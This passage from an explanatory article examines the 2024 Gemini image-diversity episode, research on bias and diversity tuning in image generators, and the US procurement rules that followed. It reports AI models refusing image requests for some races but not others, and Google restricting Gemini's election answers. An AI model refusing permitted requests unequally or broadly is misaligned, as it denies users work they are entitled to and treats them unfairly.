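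g(a) = −a log(a) − (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(k − 1)],

with logarithms to base k. Take a question where the right answer is "men" and the only alternative is "women", so k = 2. A model that is right 90% of the time has a = 0.9, and its diversity score is at most 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47. To reach 1 it must answer "women" half the time, which cuts its accuracy to 50%. If it is always right, its diversity score is 0.

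The formula is correct, but it only applies to questions that each have one right answer, where nobody needs variety. An open-ended request, such as a picture of someone walking a dog, has no right answer, so variety doesn't make the response less accurate. Huang and colleagues scored the two kinds separately, and the language models distinguished between them well. GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual gender questions correctly. In open-ended scenarios, the language models' choices generally matched the statistics only about as often as random guesses would, which is what the researchers wanted.

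Image models did much worse. DALL-E 3 was right on 58% of the factual requests about gender and 30% of those about race, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. The requests were strange, however, because they asked for a portrait of a person "representing" the highest or lowest value of a statistic. The fairness scores should also be read with care, because a generator that always drew a man would get a perfect score for treating all questions alike.

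The conflict mostly disappears if software can separate factual requests from open-ended ones, and language models do this well enough to help. That favours the engineering and foreseeable-use explanations over the idea that Google faced an unavoidable choice. To confirm this for Gemini, Google would have to rerun its February 2024 system with the tuning on, with it off, and with an added step that first checks whether a request is factual.

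### Is there one correct picture?

Sorting requests this way assumes that someone can tell which ones have a right answer. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, doubt that the line is always clear. They point to the musical *Hamilton*, which won acclaim with actors of colour as the Founding Fathers. Their approach comes from agonistic pluralism, a political theory that treats conflict over meaning as a permanent part of democracy and tries to make it productive.

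They asked 29 students at one American university to choose a subject, such as "a Syrian refugee" or "World War II", and make a collage of ten pictures with a plain image generator. The students then tried to improve it with three other versions:

- The "diverse" version rewrote the prompt to vary people's descent and gender, using an instruction that had allegedly leaked from DALL-E.
- The "reformulative" version offered more detailed wordings to choose from.
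- The "agonistic" version searched Wikipedia for contested aspects of the subject and offered several interpretations, each with a reason and a source.

Inserting diversity automatically did not make students value it more. They gave diversity as a reason for adding a picture about a quarter of the time with the diverse version, slightly less often than with the plain generator, and nearly half the time with the agonistic version. They also replaced an average of 3.1 pictures when using the agonistic version, compared with 1.7 when using the diverse one.

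Many students found the automatically added racial diversity inauthentic. One, who had chosen the Chinese Communist Revolution, thought the racially varied figures seemed modern and out of place. Another, shown a mixed group of Second World War soldiers, worried that such pictures could encourage "colorblind racism". Not everyone objected, and one student thought a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus was realistic.

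The suffragettes are a harder case. A student making a collage about the women's suffrage movement hesitated to include women who were not white, because many American suffragette leaders had held racist views. The student changed their mind after the agonistic version described Black women who had led suffrage organisations of their own. An all-white picture of the movement would not have been false, but it would have left out something important, and a more diverse picture was also accurate.

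This works for the suffragettes because the history was mixed, but it doesn't work for Gemini's Asian German soldiers. The agonistic version could also stray from what the user meant. A student who asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence got pictures that drew on Haiti's declaration, and felt they had been narrow-minded. Someone preparing a lesson on Philadelphia in 1776 might have been annoyed instead.

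Shaw and colleagues mainly measured reflection, or how far people reconsidered their assumptions, whereas most users of an image generator want a picture. Political context also may not explain all of the difference, since students rated the agonistic and reformulative versions about equally for control and appropriateness. Both versions let the user choose among suggestions, each with a small sample picture, before generating the main pictures. The diverse version scored lower for control than even the plain generator, which supports Silver's complaint about changing people's words without telling them.

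The study therefore supports the view that standards are disputed, but only for subjects where more than one picture is defensible. A larger study of people who disagree politically could show which pictures nearly everyone considers wrong, but not which of the defensible pictures a company should choose.

### Is an untuned default neutral?

The default output of image generators is often more lopsided than the world it depicts. In a small student-led study, Hammad and Sowah generated 50 pictures for each of 30 occupations and classified them by hand. They ran Stable Cascade and Stable Diffusion XL directly, accessed Meta's Emu (the model behind Imagine) through WhatsApp, and used DALL-E 3 with its automatic prompt rewriting.

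| Share of women in pictures of | Stable Cascade | Stable Diffusion XL | Emu | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 0% | 0% | 12% | 82% |
| A surgeon | 0% | 2% | 18% | 82% |
| A scientist | 0% | 4% | 32% | 76% |
| A CEO | 0% | 0% | 2% | 78% |

Women make up about 39% of American doctors and 30% of scientists worldwide, according to figures the study cites. The two Stable models showed far too few women compared with either these figures or an even split, and DALL-E 3 showed too many compared with both. Women appeared in 73% of DALL-E 3's pictures of pilots, although women hold about 6% of pilot jobs. Emu's share of women was close to the real figure for scientists but not for doctors.

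Tuning can also leave the old default in place. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person", all 20 pictures showed someone who looked white, male and young. The rewritten prompts did not mention race, sex or age, so those details came from the image model. In Hammad and Sowah's test, the same product produced mostly female chief executives. The two tests used different wording and perhaps different versions, but together they show that this kind of tuning was unreliable.

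More recent work has looked for the source of the stereotypes inside the models. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, two generators from 2024 that still produced stereotyped people from neutral job prompts. It compared how Stable Diffusion 3 processed three prompts: an occupation alone, the same occupation with the stereotypical race or sex, and the occupation with the opposite one. Early in the process, the model's internal representation of the neutral prompt moved towards the stereotypical version. The emerging picture and the text influenced each other and strengthened the stereotype.

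The proposed remedy adjusts a few of the model's internal layers without changing the prompt. Its fairness score is highest when every group appears equally often, so it reflects the same value choice as the instruction supposedly extracted from Gemini.

These results support the engineers' belief that they had a real fault to correct. They also suggest that deleting the diversity instruction would not have made Gemini neutral.

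Friedrich and colleagues tested Imagen 3, the model Google used to bring pictures of people back to Gemini in August 2024. It rarely added diversity where it was inappropriate, but it showed too little where the prompt left room for it. Google may have replaced one error with the other, though this is uncertain because the Gemini app can alter a prompt before Imagen receives it, and Google has since introduced newer image models. Running both kinds of DivBench prompt through the current app, along with paired requests for white and Black couples, would show whether either of the 2024 faults remains.

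Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reported that in August 2026 users in France accused Google's AI search tool of racial bias because its written advice changed sharply with the nationality named in a question. If the accusation is right, the tool was repeating a stereotype, the kind of error that Gemini's diversity tuning was supposed to prevent in pictures.

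## How the episode entered government policy on AI bias

Politicians took up the complaints about Gemini within days, first in India, where the dispute concerned a text answer. In February 2024 a post on X showed Gemini's reply when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* quotes Gemini's statement that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Gemini reportedly gave no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, wrote that the reply about Modi broke India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal code. Google answered that it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that this did not exempt the company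 from the law.

Chandrasekhar's ministry then told companies to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" models to Indian users, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). Chandrasekhar said start-ups did not need permission, although the advisory made no exception for them. A second advisory on 15 March dropped the permission requirement but kept a labelling rule, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains. Meanwhile, Google restricted the election questions Gemini would answer in India, "out of an abundance of caution". A complaint about unequal answers had therefore led to more refusals, which made the treatment of politicians more equal by giving users less information about all of them.

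In the United States, the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis wrote to Sundar Pichai on 3 June 2024, and Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, the future vice president, co-signed the letter (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). The senators asked whether Google had known about the faults before release, which decisions had led to "diverse" Founding Fathers, and whether it would commit to "prioritizing factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints". They also complained that Google had made no public statement about Gemini's text answers. Their question about prior knowledge was probably the most useful, because a full answer would test the claim by Solana's sources that the team had been warned.

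In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Alphabet and 15 other technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He wanted to know whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to censor content, although Google and its former employees had attributed Gemini's faults to causes inside the company.

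### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It restricts which language models federal agencies may buy, and its opening section justifies this with three examples:

- "One major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures.
- "Another AI model" refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races.
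- "An AI model" asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order does not name Google, but the pictures it describes are plainly Gemini's. Gizmodo's *Can MechaHitler Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test?* also interprets the misgendering example as a reference to Gemini, and the refusals closely resemble the ones users had reported. The three examples read like a pattern across several AI models, but they may all be about Gemini.

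The order also states that the model altered historical figures because it "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Raghavan had instead described an oversight in tuning that missed some cases. In both accounts, Google sought variety on purpose, but they differ on whether it knowingly put variety ahead of accuracy. No public evidence establishes that it did. Even the instruction supposedly extracted from Gemini fits either account, since whoever wrote it may have ranked diversity above accuracy or may not have considered historical subjects such as Vikings.

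"Trained" may be inaccurate as well, at least for the image model, if Gemini relied on prompt rewriting.

Agencies may buy only language models developed in accordance with the order's two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis. It must give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
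- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The historical pictures, the order's leading example, might not breach its rule for developers. That rule covers only what developers do "intentionally", and according to Google, nobody intended the pictures. They would still breach the order's requirement of historical accuracy.

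The order cites the Gemini episode as an example, but it defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", which does not describe Imagen 2. A language model that rewrote the prompts would fit the definition, so the order might cover the component that caused the trouble, but only if an agency bought it. The order does not cover private sales, on the ground that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" them.

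### From the order to contracts

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, 120 days to write guidance, but OMB took three weeks longer. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), required agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models at once and to amend existing contracts where practicable. By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that broke the principles. National security systems are exempt. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

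Compliance works mainly through documents. An agency must always request four things: the acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. For riskier uses it can also ask for:

- the standing instructions that guide the model's answers, especially where information is "subject to individual interpretation";
- the kinds of output that safety filters block;
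- the results and methods of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics;
- any changes made to comply with foreign regulations.

Under the guidance, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They should apply the guidance to image generators "where practicable", so the weakest requirement covers the technology in the order's leading example.

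Vought's memorandum M-26-04 restates both principles in the executive order's wording, but drops the words "such as DEI" from the end of the sentence about dogmas. The original words remain in force because a budget memorandum cannot amend an executive order, but agencies that copied the memorandum used the shorter version. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) went further, with a contract clause that forbids a system to favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The department can withhold payment, suspend the system or end the contract if a supplier does not correct a breach.

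The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, changed its position more than once. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), still named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma, as quoted in JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. The June draft still referred to dogmas but dropped that example, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

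Suppliers objected to both the vagueness and the liability. One industry coalition argued that contractors who only resell or operate a model cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (reported in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA not to apply the principles to the ordinary decisions about training data that every developer has to make.

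GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause also drops the word "historical" before "accuracy", though that word had fit the Gemini images well. The remaining provisions on neutrality mostly let the government check for it. The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and suspend its use at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the supplier's share of the cost of removing the model cannot exceed 25% of the affected order.

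| Document | Date | Rule on neutrality | Names DEI as a dogma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | July 2025 | No slant towards "ideological dogmas" | Yes |
| M-26-04 | December 2025 | The same | No |
| GSA, first draft | March 2026 | The same | Yes |
| Energy Department clause | May 2026 | No default favour to any party, ideology or viewpoint | No |
| GSA, second draft | June 2026 | No slant towards "ideological dogmas" | No |
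| GSA, final clause | October 2026 | No general duty; government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | No |

The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal regulations that applies before formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers chatbots and document tools in which a language model is a material feature. GSA removed the principles from most of the clause, but contractors must still supply documents about them on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" and thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

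The Pentagon moved in the opposite direction. Its AI strategy had already defined responsible AI as free from "ideological 'tuning'" (Inside Government Contracts, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). That definition treats tuning as the source of bias, but the evidence on image generators' defaults shows that untuned models can be badly skewed. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded buyers in a memo that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates attached to the memo. Buyers can adapt them to choose the documents they need, instruct bidders, and write the principles into contracts. A company selling the same model to both agencies could face an explicit neutrality requirement in one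 contract and only a "reasonable efforts" duty of accuracy in the other.

None of this coverage mentions a supplier losing a contract or paying a penalty for breaching the principles. The government did order agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in 2026, but Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* attributes the order to a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use them for "all lawful purposes".

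### Two test prompts

Under the rules, historical accuracy would determine how a system should answer a request for "a Founding Father", whether in words or in a picture. Google, Lummis and most of Gemini's critics would agree on the result. A user who wants the cast of *Hamilton* can ask for it, because the neutrality principle allows judgments that the user prompts. For this request, the policy gives suppliers a financial reason to meet a standard that hardly anyone disputes.

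A request for "a typical American family" is much harder. Any picture has to show people of some race and some number of parents and children, and no historical record determines the right combination. The order's opening section counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. Read literally, that includes varying the families, and also adjusting them to match census figures for accuracy. A developer could avoid the charge by leaving the output as training produced it, whether or not it was accurate.

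M-26-04 handles this request better because it lets the agency ask how the developer deals with questions open to interpretation. The developer might explain that the system shows four different families and tells the user so. Even an official who considered that choice ideological would struggle to call it a breach, since the order's neutrality principle exempts judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user". The order therefore allows diversity tuning if the developer discloses it, and disclosure would also meet Nate Silver's objection to secretly changing users' words.

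Under GSA's final clause, what counts as "unsolicited ideological content" depends on the tester. One official might apply the phrase to a family with two fathers, and another to four white families in a row. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. She worried that it could be "code" for refusing to work with a company whose content officials disliked.

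### Whether the rules are themselves neutral

The case for the policy starts with the government as a customer. Civil servants use these models to summarise evidence and answer the public, so agencies have good reason to want accurate answers and to know about any hidden instructions that shape them. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped design the order, described the aim as "a standard of truthfulness" in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

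The argument for disclosure is strong. If a buyer had examined Gemini in February 2024 using M-26-04's longer list, they might have noticed that the standing instructions lacked an exception for history, and they would have found the unequal refusals by requesting images of white couples and Black couples. The four documents that agencies must always request might not have revealed either problem. A short model summary could easily omit diversity tuning, as Google's launch announcement did.

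Critics object that a rule cannot be neutral if it names one side's ideas as dogma. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made this argument in a report carried by Jewish World Review, noting that the order lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism as concepts to keep out of AI models but nothing from the right. He added that the order could face a First Amendment challenge, depending on how the government applied it, because officials may not force private companies to express a viewpoint. The Brennan Center (2025) predicted that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology and that AI would become less reliable. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asked what freedom from DEI "dogma" would mean in practice, since it surely could not require algorithms to favour discrimination.

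Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", which weakens the defense that DEI is only an example. That defense relies on the words "such as" and on the demand for "nonpartisan" tools in the same sentence, which a model that slanted its answers to the right would also violate. It holds that DEI comes first because it was the failure people had just seen. The AI Action Plan, which the administration published at the same time, also weakens this defense. It recommended deleting references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from a federal framework for managing AI risk, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*. R Street, a free-market think tank that supported much of the plan, still saw a danger of government overreach.

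The objection is valid against the text of the order but weaker against M-26-04 and the Energy Department's clause, which ask for neutrality without singling out an ideology. Even with neutral wording, someone still has to decide what counts as bias. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought GSA's final clause offered "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the drafts but could still let an official pressure a supplier.

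BSA, a software industry group, had asked GSA to replace "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" with widely available tests. Its members have an interest in predictable rules, but the proposal would help others too. If an agency published its paired prompts, outsiders could check whether it tested for favouritism towards both parties, and suppliers could see what counted as a failing answer before they risked losing a contract.
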